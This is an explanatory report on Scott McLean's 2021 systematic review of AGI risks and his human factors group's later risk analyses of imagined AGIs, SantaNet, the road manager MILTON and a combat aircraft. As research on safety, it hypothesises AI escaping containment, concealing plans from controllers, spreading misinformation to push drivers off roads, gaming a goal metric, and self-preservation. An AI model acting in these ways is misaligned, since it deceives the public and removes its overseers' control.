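# Scott McLean's systematic review of the risks of artificial general intelligence

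## Why human factors researchers took up the risks of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people can. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about whether people could keep such a system under control. In August 2021, six researchers, most of them from outside both fields, reviewed this debate in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021). Their paper was a systematic review, a literature review that fixes its search terms and selection rules in advance and reports them so that others can repeat it. Only 16 peer-reviewed journal articles met their criteria.

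Scott McLean, the review's lead author, worked in human factors at the University of the Sunshine Coast (UniSC) in Queensland, Australia. Human factors and ergonomics is the study of how people, tools and organisations work together, and the design of these systems to be safe and usable. Its practitioners usually study cockpits, control rooms, hospital wards and roads, and they came to AGI through their work on accidents.

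### Accidents as the work of a whole system

When a car leaves a wet road on a bend and hits a tree, a police report may blame the driver for speeding. A human factors investigator would accept that speeding contributed, but would also ask what else did. Perhaps the car gave no warning that its tyres were losing grip. The road authority may have set the speed limit for dry weather and never installed a barrier. The driver's employer may have set a delivery schedule that only a speeding driver could meet, and the regulator may have had no rule against such schedules. Punishing the driver would fix none of these problems, so another driver could crash there for the same reasons.

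Researchers in the field use the term sociotechnical system for the people, technology, organisations and rules that together produce an outcome none of them produces alone. A risk control, which is any measure meant to prevent or limit a harm, can therefore be far removed from where the harm occurs. A law on working hours is a control, as is a barrier. McLean and colleagues cite safety science research which found that adverse events share a common network of contributing factors, and they give this as a reason for people who study AGI risk to borrow the discipline's methods. The reasoning is plausible, but that research concerns existing systems that have failed, and there had been no AGI accidents to compare with them.

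McLean came to this work through sport. According to UniSC's staff profile *Scott McLean*, he trained in exercise science and earned a doctorate in 2018 for applying human factors methods to performance analysis in football. According to a later profile, UniSC's *Dr Scott McLean*, the thesis won a national prize and he is an award-winning football coach. In 2018 he and his co-authors analysed the passing networks behind the goals of the 2016 European Championship. A year later they modelled elite women's netball with Work Domain Analysis, a method that maps a system from its purposes down to its physical parts. He also worked on accidents in outdoor recreation and on models of the road safety system. Leaders in Sport's *Dr Scott McLean* lists defence and AI safety among his fields and describes him as director of a consultancy and an adjunct associate professor at the university.

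Paul Salmon created the university's Centre for Human Factors and Sociotechnical Systems, and UniSC's *Professor Paul Salmon* lists road and rail safety, aviation, defence, healthcare and sport among the areas in which he has worked. The same methods apply across these fields because they describe tasks, goals and connections, whatever the system is made of. They do not supply knowledge of how an AI system works inside, and the group had little of that to draw on, though one co-author of the review, Chris Baber, worked in a school of computer science.

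### What the group meant by AGI, and what it expected

The group distinguished artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) from AGI. It defined ANI as AI that performs only the specific tasks it was built for and cannot apply its skill in settings for which it has no training. Its examples were systems of the day: the Go program AlphaGo, Apple's assistant Siri, and the self-driving cars of Tesla and Uber. It defined AGI as any non-human agent with intelligence at or above the human level.

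That definition is wide, and the group did not always keep to it. In January 2019, Salmon, Tony Carden and Peter Hancock wrote *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence* for general readers in The Conversation. The article described AGI as having human-level intelligence, with "artificial super intelligence" following soon after. By December 2020, the group was describing AGI as far beyond human intellect from the start. The difference matters because most of the group's warnings concern machines that no engineer can understand, which pose different problems from machines about as clever as a competent engineer.

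Three beliefs of the time made the subject urgent, and one was about when AGI would arrive. The review estimates that AI will pass human intelligence between 2040 and 2070, citing earlier surveys of experts. These surveys were weak evidence. One of them, summarised in AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, polled 21 people at a conference on AGI. Their median answers gave a 10% chance of a machine passing a Turing test (holding a conversation that people cannot tell from a human's) by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. People who attend an AGI conference probably expect AGI sooner than most, and passing a Turing test is not the same as exceeding human intelligence. Salmon, Hancock and Carden had given a wider range in 2019, from 2029 to the end of the century. The university's page for the project, UniSC's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, went further than either and claimed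 a consensus that AGI would arrive by 2050. There was no such consensus. The review itself reports much scepticism among experts about whether AGI would ever arrive, and assumes for its own purposes that it will.

The group also took seriously the hypothesis of recursive self-improvement, in which an AGI designs a more intelligent version of itself, that version designs a better one, and so on, possibly altering the original goals along the way. The group's third belief, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was that people might have only one chance to get the controls right. If the first AGI is obsolete almost as soon as it runs, controls designed for it may not work on its successors.

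The third belief depends heavily on the second. Developers can learn from early failures, as the aviation industry did, if AI improves over years through a series of systems that people use and study, but not if it improves in days. In 2020 nobody had evidence to settle which would happen, and the group based its argument on the worse case, as safety engineers generally do.

### The case for human factors, and three kinds of control

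Salmon, Hancock and Carden's argument in The Conversation begins with how societies restrain people. Many of those restraints work through consciousness, emotion and moral values: people feel shame, fear prison, care what their neighbours think. An AGI would need none of these attributes to do harm, so the existing restraints would not be enough. The authors then asked for work on three sets of controls:

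- controls on the people who design and develop AGI, so that they build safe systems;
- controls inside the AGI, such as common sense, morals, operating procedures and rules for making decisions;
- controls in the wider system where the AGI operates, such as regulation, codes of practice, monitoring and infrastructure.

Similar schemes already existed. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, had sorted proposals into action by society, external constraints on an AGI's behaviour and safe internal design. Both their scheme and the one by Salmon and his co-authors have a class for internal design. Sotala and Yampolskiy also have one for external constraints, including confinement, which means keeping the AGI cut off from the world. Salmon and his co-authors instead have one for developers, and their wider system includes routine matters such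 as standard operating procedures and maintenance, where a researcher who has spent years on road crashes would look first.

They also explained how an analyst might test controls before any AGI existed. The analyst models a system's existing controls and how an AGI would probably behave among them, then looks for hazards the controls fail to prevent. For each one, the analyst designs a new control and runs the model again to see whether the hazard has gone. The results depend almost entirely on how the AGI's behaviour is modelled. In 2019 an analyst had only an invented description of an AGI to work from, without the specifications, prototypes and operators to interview that are available for a new aircraft or signalling system.

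Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) made the academic case for applying human factors to AGI in *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*. They used the example of "Prometheus", the fictional AGI that opens the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. They identified fifteen categories of human factors method and concluded that all of them could contribute to the design of an AGI, although some methods would need extending. They also concluded that this work should begin immediately.

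This is an argument for a research programme and should be read as one. The researchers were judging the usefulness of their own discipline against a single fictional case, and because all fifteen categories passed, the test does not help anyone choose between them. Their more modest point is harder to dismiss. If an AGI ever runs a power grid or a hospital, there will be operators, procedures, handovers and regulators around it, and people who know how these arrangements fail should help design them.

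Self-improvement affects the three kinds of control unequally. A system that can rewrite itself can, in principle, rewrite the rules inside it. Controls on developers apply before that point, and controls in the AGI's surroundings, such as a physical limit on what a machine can operate, are not part of its code. The group therefore has a better reason than professional habit to be interested in the wider system, at least until an AGI is clever enough to get around the controls in its surroundings too.

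### SantaNet

The group's most accessible example is a humorous article with a serious purpose. On 23 December 2020, Salmon, Gemma Read, Jason Thompson, McLean and Carden published *The ghost of Christmas yet to come* in The Conversation. In it, an AGI called SantaNet replaces Santa Claus. Nobody involved means any harm, and SantaNet's goal is to deliver gifts to all the world's deserving children in one night.

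The people who set SantaNet's goal left it to define "deserving". To find out which children have been good, SantaNet might covertly watch every child all year. It would then judge them by its own ethical standard, which could mean discrimination on a very large scale. There are about 2 billion children under 14, and SantaNet can skip a delivery for every name on the naughty list. If success is the share of deserving children who receive a gift, it can improve its score by delivering more gifts or by making fewer children deserving, and the second takes less work. So it could raise the standard for good behaviour or give children incentives to misbehave.

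Making the toys creates a different hazard, based on Bostrom's "paperclip problem", in which an AGI told to maximise paperclip production turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. SantaNet might consume the planet's resources making presents, and mine coal on a huge scale for the children on the naughty list. On Christmas Eve, a country might refuse to let SantaNet's drones into its airspace as sunrise approaches, and it is unclear what SantaNet would do then. Parents who discover a drone in their child's bedroom could be harmed.

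A few of the dangers do not come from SantaNet's goal. Malicious groups could hack it for surveillance or terrorism. It might also meet other AGIs working on climate or food security, and either fight them or agree with them that a smaller human population would make the planet easier to manage.

SantaNet could do all this even if it knew what parents meant by the goal, as long as its design rewards pursuing the goal as written. A critic can fairly reply that the story assumes a design with one fixed objective and nothing to weigh against it, which a competent developer would not build. The authors in effect answer this with their three kinds of control, which are meant to ensure that developers don't build such a system, that the machine has other values to weigh, and that airspace rules and engineering limits on other technology still hold if both of those fail. The article is evidence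 only that harm *can* follow from a benevolent goal, not that any particular scenario is likely.

### Who was building AGI, and who paid for the risk research

In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, identified 45 active AGI projects. McLean and colleagues cite his findings that most of the projects had no identifiable engagement with safety and that nine had military connections. They also repeat his inference that risk was not a primary concern of AGI research and development.

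Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, repeated the survey with a wider search and found 72 active projects. They also found that about 70 had been active in 2017, so the original count of 45 was much too low. Most of the 72 were still not active on safety, and again nine had military connections. But the researchers used only published information, so they could not distinguish projects that worked on safety without saying so from those that did no safety work. They counted any military connection "however limited", including a defence agency's grant for basic research, and found no major strategic military programme.

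Counting projects also gives a one-person effort on a code-sharing site the same weight as DeepMind or OpenAI, which were already among the four largest. The biggest projects had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. Baum had found corporate projects more likely than academic ones to be active on safety, so "most projects" is a poor guide to where most of the work was happening. The surveys do support a narrower claim, which was enough for the group's purpose: dozens of teams were trying to build AGI, and while many of them were active on safety, most showed no public sign of dedicated work on it.

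By then the Australian Research Council, a federal funding agency, had agreed to pay for a response. In December 2019 UniSC announced in *Managing AI risks and reducing methane from cows* that Salmon had won A$460,522 over three years to produce a framework for managing safe AI systems. This is the project funded by grant DP200100399, which the review acknowledges. The council's funding record, *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the same sum, the same title as the university's project page, and dates of December 2020 to December 2023. The council's 2021 entry in the federal grants register gives A$506,574.20, which is the same award with 10% goods and services tax added.

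The grant committed the group to forecasting the risks of AGI systems and identifying controls to reduce them. McLean and his colleagues had already begun the groundwork, searching the databases for their review on 26 August 2020, almost four months before the grant's official term began.

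## How the 2021 review was done and what it found

McLean and colleagues wanted to know what risks AGI poses, and how far years of discussion in books, blogs and white papers had led to formal scientific study. They submitted the review to the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* in January 2021, and it appeared online on 13 August. The journal did not place it in an issue until 2023, more than two years after the search, so some writers cite it as a 2023 paper.

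### From 136 records to 16 articles

The researchers searched Scopus, Web of Science and the database of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) using two groups of terms. The first group covered the technology and consisted of "artificial general intelligence", "artificial superintelligence", "strong AI", "technological singularity" and "technological explosion". The second covered the concern and had nine terms, including "safety", "risk", "threat", "unintended behaviour" and "value". They filtered the results to articles in English.

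The review included only peer-reviewed journal articles that focused on the risks of AI with at least human-level intelligence. It excluded articles that dealt only with narrow AI, only with how to build an AGI or only with when one would arrive, as well as commentaries on the different viewpoints in the debate. It also excluded conference papers, reviews, editorials, books, reports from outside academic publishing, and papers on arXiv, the website where many AI researchers post their work.

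The database searches returned 136 records: 61 from Scopus, 58 from Web of Science and 17 from the ACM. After removing 39 duplicates, the team screened 97 titles and abstracts and rejected 80. They read the other 17 articles in full and kept 11. They also read 18 articles found in the bibliographies of eligible articles and kept five. These five made up nearly a third of the final 16, which suggests that the database search missed many relevant articles.

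### Six categories of risk and the measures against them

McLean and colleagues sorted the risks in these articles into six categories:

- AGI removing itself from the control of its owners or managers, which covers failures of containment during development or afterwards;
- AGIs being given or developing unsafe goals, including goals that change as an AGI improves itself;
- development of unsafe AGI, meaning the effects of a race to be first, such as poor-quality systems and political conflict;
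- AGIs with poor ethics, morals and values, which may have the wrong morals or be unable to reason morally at all;
- inadequate management of AGI, meaning weaknesses in existing risk management and law;
- existential risks, meaning dangers to humanity as a whole, including mass suffering.

McLean and his colleagues listed the risks in each article but did not assign the articles to the six categories, so this report matches them by subject in the examples below. They also compared the categories with the societal, external and internal groups in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*.

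Loss of control belongs with the external constraints. In two of the articles on it, both from 2012, Yampolskiy wrote about confining an AGI, and Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote about an "Oracle AI", which would only answer questions. Both proposals would restrict what the AGI can affect. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported a consensus that external constraints might gain time with less advanced AGIs but would be useless against a truly superintelligent one. However, they classed the Oracle AI as an internal constraint, while McLean and colleagues listed it under confinement, so the boundary between the two groups is loose.

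Unsafe goals and poor ethics are both matters of internal design. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) modelled how disagreement among experts affects a risk estimate. The experts included Bostrom and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, who differ on whether containment would fail, whether people could make an AGI's goals safe, and whether an AGI might make its own goals safe. The estimate can change greatly depending on the judgements used, so Baum and his colleagues recommended formal surveys of experts. Goertzel and Joel Pitt proposed more direct controls: stable goal systems, and slow early self-improvement with people closely involved.

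Two of the reviewed articles take different approaches to ethics. Boyles (2018) argued for building artificial moral agents. Miles Brundage (2014) examined the limits of giving machines an ethics. Müller (2014) reports in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, his editorial to the journal issue containing Brundage's article, that Brundage found those limits serious and rooted in the nature of ethics itself. Brundage proposed instead looking more broadly at the social setting in which people and AGIs would meet.

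Societal measures are needed to address the race to build AGI and the inadequate management of AGI. Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri modelled the race in 2020 as an all-pay contest, in which every competitor bears the cost of competing but only the winner gets the prize. They suggested adding a second prize, taxing AGI and using government purchasing to steer innovation. Nindler asked in 2019 whether the United Nations could manage existential risks from AI, and proposed a treaty, international oversight and an enforcement agency, with force as a last resort. Sotala and Yampolskiy also favoured regulation, mainly because they considered an AGI arms race one of the worst possible scenarios, but they could not say which form of regulation would work best.

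Existential risk falls outside the three groups. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor wrote in 2017 about outcomes worse than extinction, in which a superintelligence causes suffering on an enormous scale. One of their controls is a fallback goal that would take over if the main goal failed. In a 2019 article, James Miller argued that people should be more hopeful about humanity's survival if there is good evidence for both unfriendly AGI and a "great filter" (a barrier that stops nearly all civilisations from spreading through space) than if there is good evidence for only one of them. McLean and colleagues listed this argument as a control, although no one could put it into practice.

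### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Only one of the 16 articles combined societal measures, external constraints and internal constraints in one model. It used a fault tree, which starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the method comes from the nuclear industry. The analyst joins events with logic gates. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while the event above an OR gate happens if any event below it does.

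Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied this to one kind of accident. People build a "seed AI" that can improve itself. It becomes superintelligent, gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and uses that advantage to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
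2. Somebody creates a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Preventing any one of these events prevents this kind of catastrophe. Barrett and Baum then drew arrows from five possible interventions to the events each could influence. Review boards could steer money away from a dangerous project or require it to use containment. Confinement would make escape harder, and research could improve the chances of giving the AI safe goals. The other two interventions were enhancing human abilities and having some AIs restrain others.

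The tree has no probabilities because its authors considered many of the quantities too uncertain. If it had them, the chance of catastrophe would be the product of the six probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. That product would be about 53% if every condition had a 90% chance, and under 2% if every condition had a 50% chance. These figures are only arithmetic, but they show that readers can learn little from the tree about the size of the risk until someone estimates its inputs.

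Even some of the gates are uncertain. One part of the tree divides safety measures into those that developers build in before launch and those they apply while the AI is improving itself. An AND gate would mean that safety fails only if both sets of measures fail, while an OR gate would mean that the failure of either set is enough. Barrett and Baum did not know which was right and labelled the gate "AND/OR?". They were less careful with containment. One sentence in their text says it fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, and the next says both must fail. The second version must be correct, since an AI that gets past the limits on self-improvement may still be contained.

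The model also leaves out containment by the rest of society, which is a more important omission from a human factors point of view. Barrett and Baum recognised that society could contain an AI, but the only containment measures they modelled as interventions were those built into an AI and those in which AIs restrain one another. Apart from the review boards, the most complete model in the sample therefore has little about the operators, procedures and infrastructure that McLean's group usually studies.

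### Mostly argument, and mostly about unspecified machines

None of the 16 articles tested an AI system. Eight are philosophical discussions, which develop arguments from existing theories and concepts. Five use models, two assess existing standards or law, and one surveys university students in Taiwan.

Of the five studies under the broad heading "Models," only Barrett and Baum's fault tree and the study of expert disagreement are risk analyses in the engineering sense. They have two authors in common, so the formal risk analysis in this literature came almost entirely from one small group of researchers. The other three are Naudé and Dimitri's contest model, Miller's argument in terms of probabilities, and work by Narain and colleagues that borrows models of how technologies spread and how predators and prey interact.

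McLean and colleagues found that only three articles described what the AGI would do. The Taiwanese survey asked about 12 occupations, self-driving cars and smart homes, and Narain and colleagues considered AGI in manufacturing, communication and technology. The third specified a malicious AGI but not what work it would do. The lack of such descriptions across the literature is probably the most useful observation in the review. Most formal methods of risk assessment begin with a description of tasks and goals, and the better ones also need a description of the surrounding system. An analyst cannot work out how a handover between an AGI and a hospital's night staff might go wrong without knowing what the AGI does there.

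Few articles dealt with particular fields of use. The reviewers noted a lack of work on defence and healthcare, although the survey did include surgeon as one of its occupations. They suggested that defence research might be secret or might not focus on risk, given that some AGI projects had military connections. It may also be that researchers who study autonomous weapons mostly write about narrow AI, which the review excluded.

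These observations account for three of the five gaps that McLean and colleagues named: little modelling, few studies of particular fields, and little information about the AGI's specifications, goals and tasks. The fourth was the small amount of peer-reviewed literature. They noted that fewer than a third of the 314 references in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey were peer-reviewed journal articles, and many of those were not directly about AI. The fifth was the lack of agreed terms. They counted seven names for machine intelligence at or above the human level across 16 articles. They proposed a Delphi study, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions until they approach agreement.

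McLean and his colleagues were concerned about the fourth gap mainly because policymakers might not take AGI seriously without more peer-reviewed research. They noted that bodies such as the World Health Organization rely on such research, as do many legal and regulatory decisions. Their argument is plausible, but their evidence is about how peer review is regarded in general. They cite no case of a policymaker who dismissed the risks of AGI because the research had not appeared in journals.

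### What the search missed

The review's most serious weakness is that it excluded conference papers. McLean and colleagues acknowledged that computer scientists publish much of their new research at conferences, and that relevant work might also exist on arXiv and in other formats they had excluded. They replied that they had used three databases and a comprehensive set of terms, and that they did not mean to diminish the other literature, much of which had shaped thinking in the field.

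This does not answer the objection, because searching more databases cannot recover papers that the rules exclude, and the value of peer review is no reason to exclude conferences that use it. The conference behind Müller's special issue accepted 11 of 39 submissions after double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. Under the rules, a paper from that conference counted only if a journal later printed it. The rules also excluded *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), which collected the safety problems researchers had identified and recent attempts to solve them. That paper would have been a better starting point for anyone looking for technical work on AGI safety in 2020.

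Journal articles are missing from the review as well. Müller's special issue on the risks of AGI appeared in 2014 in the journal that later published the review. Of its nine research papers, only Brundage's is among the 16. Some of the others concern AGI design or the record of AI predictions, so the rules may have properly excluded them. The absence of Steve Omohundro's paper is harder to explain, since he argued that even an AI built to win at chess could become dangerous by acquiring resources. Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox's 2013 journal article "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence" is also absent, although its title contains a term from each search group and it appears in Barrett and Baum's bibliography. McLean and colleagues did not list the articles they rejected, so readers cannot tell whether they missed these two or rejected them.

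The search probably missed some articles because of its choice of terms. It included "artificial superintelligence" but not "superintelligence" alone, and "technological explosion" but not the more usual "intelligence explosion". Müller had observed in 2014 that none of his authors used "singularity" for the future of AI, and that people preferred terms such as "superintelligence" and "AGI". Coverage of a second special issue, in the journal *Informatica*, was similarly incomplete. Carey, Maas and colleagues introduced seven papers in their *Editors' Introduction to the Special Issue on "Superintelligence"*, and two of them are among the 16. Some of the other five may have failed the criteria for good reasons.

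The reference list gives Goertzel and Pitt's article as a chapter in a 2014 book, although the review's rules excluded books. This smaller inconsistency is probably harmless, because the same work had appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in 2012 and the reviewers could have included it under their rules by citing that version.

### Which findings hold up

The six categories summarize what the articles discuss fairly well, but they mix causes with outcomes. For example, an AGI with unsafe goals might escape control and then cause human extinction, and that single chain of events would fall under three categories. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, had similar trouble reconciling schemes that sort causes with schemes that sort harms. Treating the categories as six separate risks, or adding up probabilities across them, would be a mistake.

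The categories also don't show how strong the evidence is. Reviewers of medical trials normally rate each study for bias and weigh its results accordingly. McLean and colleagues describe no such appraisal, so a four-page article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* counts as much as the fault tree. A risk is on their list because at least one author discussed it, so its inclusion doesn't indicate how likely it is.

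The review's finding about methods holds up better. Omohundro's paper and András Kornai's article in the same special issue are both arguments. Kornai uses a theory from moral philosophy to claim that a sufficiently rational machine would come to understand what is moral. Adding both papers would raise the count of philosophical discussions from 8 of 16 to 10 of 18. In August 2020, journal articles about AGI risk did consist largely of argument. Few used formal risk analysis, and most gave little detail about the AGI itself.

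The absence of tests on AI systems is much weaker evidence. The review excluded articles solely about AGI engineering, as well as the conferences and websites where AI researchers usually report experiments, so it cannot show that nobody was running such tests. For the same reason, the "dearth" of literature it reports applies only to journals. The complaint about terminology holds without this limit, and the team's own search illustrates it by leaving out "superintelligence", the title of the Bostrom book they cite throughout.

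## The group's risk studies of imagined AGI systems

The group had complained that researchers rarely described what an AGI would do or where it would work, and seldom used a formal method to find its risks. To address these gaps, it described two imaginary AGIs, one that runs a state's roads and one that flies combat aircraft. Human factors researchers call such a description an envisioned world, a detailed account of a system that does not yet exist, written so that they can analyse its risks.

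### MILTON

In *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, McLean, King and colleagues (2023) described the Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network (MILTON), an imagined government-owned AGI that manages the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. Its goals are to make the road system safer, more efficient, less harmful to the environment and economically sustainable. MILTON controls the fully autonomous vehicles, the electronic signs and the surveillance systems. It shares the roads with semi-autonomous and manually driven cars, because the researchers assumed that both would still be in use in 2050. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it.

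The researchers developed this world in three online workshops. They first discussed which present-day functions of the road system an AGI could take over. They then mapped MILTON using Work Domain Analysis, which describes a system at five levels. *Sports Organizations as Complex Systems*, a study of an elite netball organisation, lists the levels as the system's purposes, the measures of progress towards them, its general functions, what its equipment can do, and its physical objects. Links between the levels connect means to ends. For instance, a road camera can detect a stopped car, which helps an operator manage traffic, which helps prevent crashes.

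This kind of map doesn't show who needs to tell whom what. For that the group used Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), a method that describes a system as linked networks of tasks, agents and information. Six of the eight authors met for two days and drew three networks:

- a task network of five broad tasks, divided into 37 sub-tasks;
- a social network of 33 agents, including cyclists, police, insurers, phone apps and MILTON itself;
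- an information network of 41 items, such as traffic status, crash data and MILTON's plans.

The five tasks were operating the road system, monitoring it, operating the AGI, managing the AGI and managing public relations. Of these, people monitored only the management of the AGI. The other two authors reviewed the networks, and the original six revised them until they agreed.

The researchers then measured how connected each network was by calculating its density, the number of links divided by the number possible. In the task network, each of the five tasks could send information to the four others, making 20 possible links. The researchers judged that 15 of these would exist, so the density was 0.75. The social network had a density of 0.51 and the information network 0.27. McLean and colleagues took the high figure for tasks as a sign that poor work on one would soon affect the rest.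 That may be true, but the figure is weak support for it, because tasks as broad as "road system operations" are bound to be connected to most of the others.

### From missing information to a named risk

The networks describe MILTON when it works. To find out how it could fail, the group used EAST Broken Links (EAST-BL), a method in which analysts remove each transfer of information in turn and work out what could go wrong. Four of the researchers first listed which of the 41 items should pass along each link. McLean then wrote down what could happen if each listed item failed to arrive.

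One link runs from operating the road system to operating the AGI, and it should carry crash and injury data. If those data do not arrive, MILTON might never detect that a new type of collision between autonomous vehicles has become common. It would then do nothing about the cause, and people would go on being hurt. McLean recorded the result as poor road safety, in the safety category. The link should also carry traffic status, environmental data and financial data. The loss of each is a separate risk, leading respectively to congestion, environmental damage and an economically unsustainable road system.

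The method works the same way when the missing information is about MILTON itself. It is reasonable to infer that if MILTON's controllers do not receive its plans, they cannot check them against what they programmed it to do and may lose control of it. Another entry needs a much larger assumption. If the managers do not pass on MILTON's objectives, in the analysis MILTON chooses its own and may escape human control to pursue them. But a system without objectives might equally do nothing. The analyst has to assume that an AGI would invent goals, because the broken link provides no evidence that it would.

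In all, the researchers identified 363 risks, 141 from the links between tasks and 222 from the links between agents.

| Category | From tasks | From agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | – | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Escape from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
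| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The totals add up to 488 because one risk can fall into several categories. For example, if MILTON doesn't know the status of the vehicles connected to it, it can't manage them safely or efficiently, so that risk counts under both headings. McLean and colleagues state that more than 80% of the risks concerned safety and efficiency. The two totals add up to 315, or 87% of the 363 risks, but that sum counts some risks twice, so the true share could be well below 80%.

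The counts also don't measure likelihood or severity. A bus company planning a slow route because it lacks traffic data counts as one risk, the same as an AGI concealing its plans. The totals depend partly on how finely the researchers divided the information. They listed MILTON's plans, behaviour, awareness and "imagination" (its simulations of possible actions) as four separate items, so its failure to keep its controllers informed appears as at least four risks. Merging these items would lower the total for escape from human control but would not make MILTON safer.

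The researchers also noted whether each risk would hinder learning or improvement in MILTON, in the road system or in both, and they call the result a core finding. Their figures add up to 362 of the 363 risks. The result is not very informative, because a measure that applies to nearly every risk cannot help anyone decide which to deal with first. It is also unsurprising, since a learning system can be expected to learn less when its data go missing.

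The 73 public relations risks are more informative. If nobody tells the public how MILTON is performing against its goals, people may come to distrust it, and the government may have to remove it even if it works well. Public projects fail in this way, but McLean and colleagues point out that earlier research on AGI had not identified the problem. They also observe that MILTON could not do its job without widespread surveillance, which the public might not accept. An analyst considering an AGI with no users and no location would be unlikely to think of either problem.

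The study's most alarming scenarios come from the social network and do not depend on missing information. MILTON would probably have no direct connection to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so it would have to influence them through apps, social media and the news media. The researchers suggest it might use these channels to spread misinformation, for instance in a campaign to get fallible human drivers off the roads. It might also lobby governments, persuade insurers to raise premiums, or make the roads harder for these drivers to use. Eventually it might recommend abolishing the road transport system because it kills people, costs a lot and pollutes. Like SantaNet, these scenarios are informed speculation, and the density figures do not make them more probable.

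### What the road study could not detect

The group used EAST-BL to consider only information that fails to arrive. False information can do more harm, because a controller may investigate a missing report but probably won't investigate a reassuring one. The researchers mention that MILTON might become dishonest, but they did not examine what would happen if the message on each link were false. They also left out the risks of connecting MILTON to the internet, including cyberattacks, and recommended separate research on them. An AGI can also cause harm with every link intact, as SantaNet would by knowingly raising the standard for good behaviour.

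The study also covers only some of the interactions among its 33 agents. The researchers write that the social network included only MILTON's links with other agents, but they report 546 links, and MILTON could have at most 64, one in each direction for each of the 32 other agents. They probably drew the whole network and then broke only MILTON's links, since they list the omission of interactions between other agents as a limitation. If so, the 363 risks don't include, for example, a failure of communication between the police and an ambulance crew at a crash.

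McLean alone carried out the broken-links analysis. Salmon reviewed it, and the other authors then revised it until they agreed. Brandon King sorted the risks into categories, and McLean reviewed the sorting. Nobody outside the team validated the networks or the risks. McLean and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that members of the team had developed both methods and had long experience of road safety research. They also say that, as far as they knew, nobody was developing an AGI to manage roads, so there were no experts on one to consult.

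The reply is partly fair, since nobody could have interviewed MILTON's operators. But most of the 33 agents already existed, and a traffic controller or an ambulance dispatcher could have told the team whether it had correctly identified the information that passes between them. AI researchers could have commented on how MILTON might behave. People with experience of a method are more likely to apply it correctly, but they can still all overlook the same thing.

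Another problem is that the team built its networks partly from the AGI literature, including its own 2021 review. That review lists escape from human control among its six risk categories, and the road study found 21 risks of escape. The road study does not independently support the review on this point, because the researchers already had the idea of escape when they decided what MILTON would be like.

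### The uncrewed combat aircraft

The group's other invented AGI operates an uncrewed combat aerial vehicle, an armed aircraft with nobody on board. Defence was one of the fields the review had found neglected. The group published on this system three times. *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022) presented the first findings at a conference in Atlanta that October. *Summoning the demon?* (Read, Salmon and colleagues, 2023), a short conference paper, applied three methods to the same system. The full study, *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024), appeared in the journal *Applied Ergonomics*.

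The 2022 paper used Work Domain Analysis-Broken Nodes. The analyst starts with the five-level map and treats one node at a time as broken, whether it is a piece of equipment, a function or a value the system should respect. The analyst then follows the links to see what else would be affected. If a sensor fails, for instance, the links lead up to the functions that depend on it and then to the purposes those functions serve. This method suits some hazards better than breaking links does. For example, an aircraft that destroys its target while ignoring the safety of civilians may have all the information it needs. The failure is in a value, which this kind of map represents as a node.

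The full study combined broken nodes with broken links, and Salmon and colleagues sorted the results into five categories:

- sub-optimal performance, where the AGI does its job badly;
- goal alignment, where it pursues its goals at the expense of other things people value;
- super-intelligence, where it becomes too intelligent for people to manage;
- over-control;
- enfeeblement.

Over-control probably means that people restrict the AGI so tightly that it cannot do its work, for example by making an aircraft wait for human approval while a missile approaches. In writing on AI safety, enfeeblement usually means that people lose skills, and eventually the ability to manage their own affairs, because they have handed too much over to machines. If an air force let its AGI plan every mission, after some years it might have no officers who could plan one. Loosening control of the AGI to avoid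 over-control can make people more dependent on it, which increases the risk of enfeeblement.

Salmon and colleagues say conventional safety management has never had to deal with goal alignment or super-intelligence. They believe the existing processes for designing defence equipment can handle most of the performance risks. For the other risks, they call for new controls on developers, inside the AGI and in the wider system, the three kinds the group proposed in 2019.

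This division is more useful to a safety manager than the 363 risks identified in the road study, because it separates problems that existing procedures can handle from problems that need new ones. It also shows why relying on reliability tests is risky, since a test of whether the aircraft hits its targets would pass an AGI that hits them by unacceptable means.

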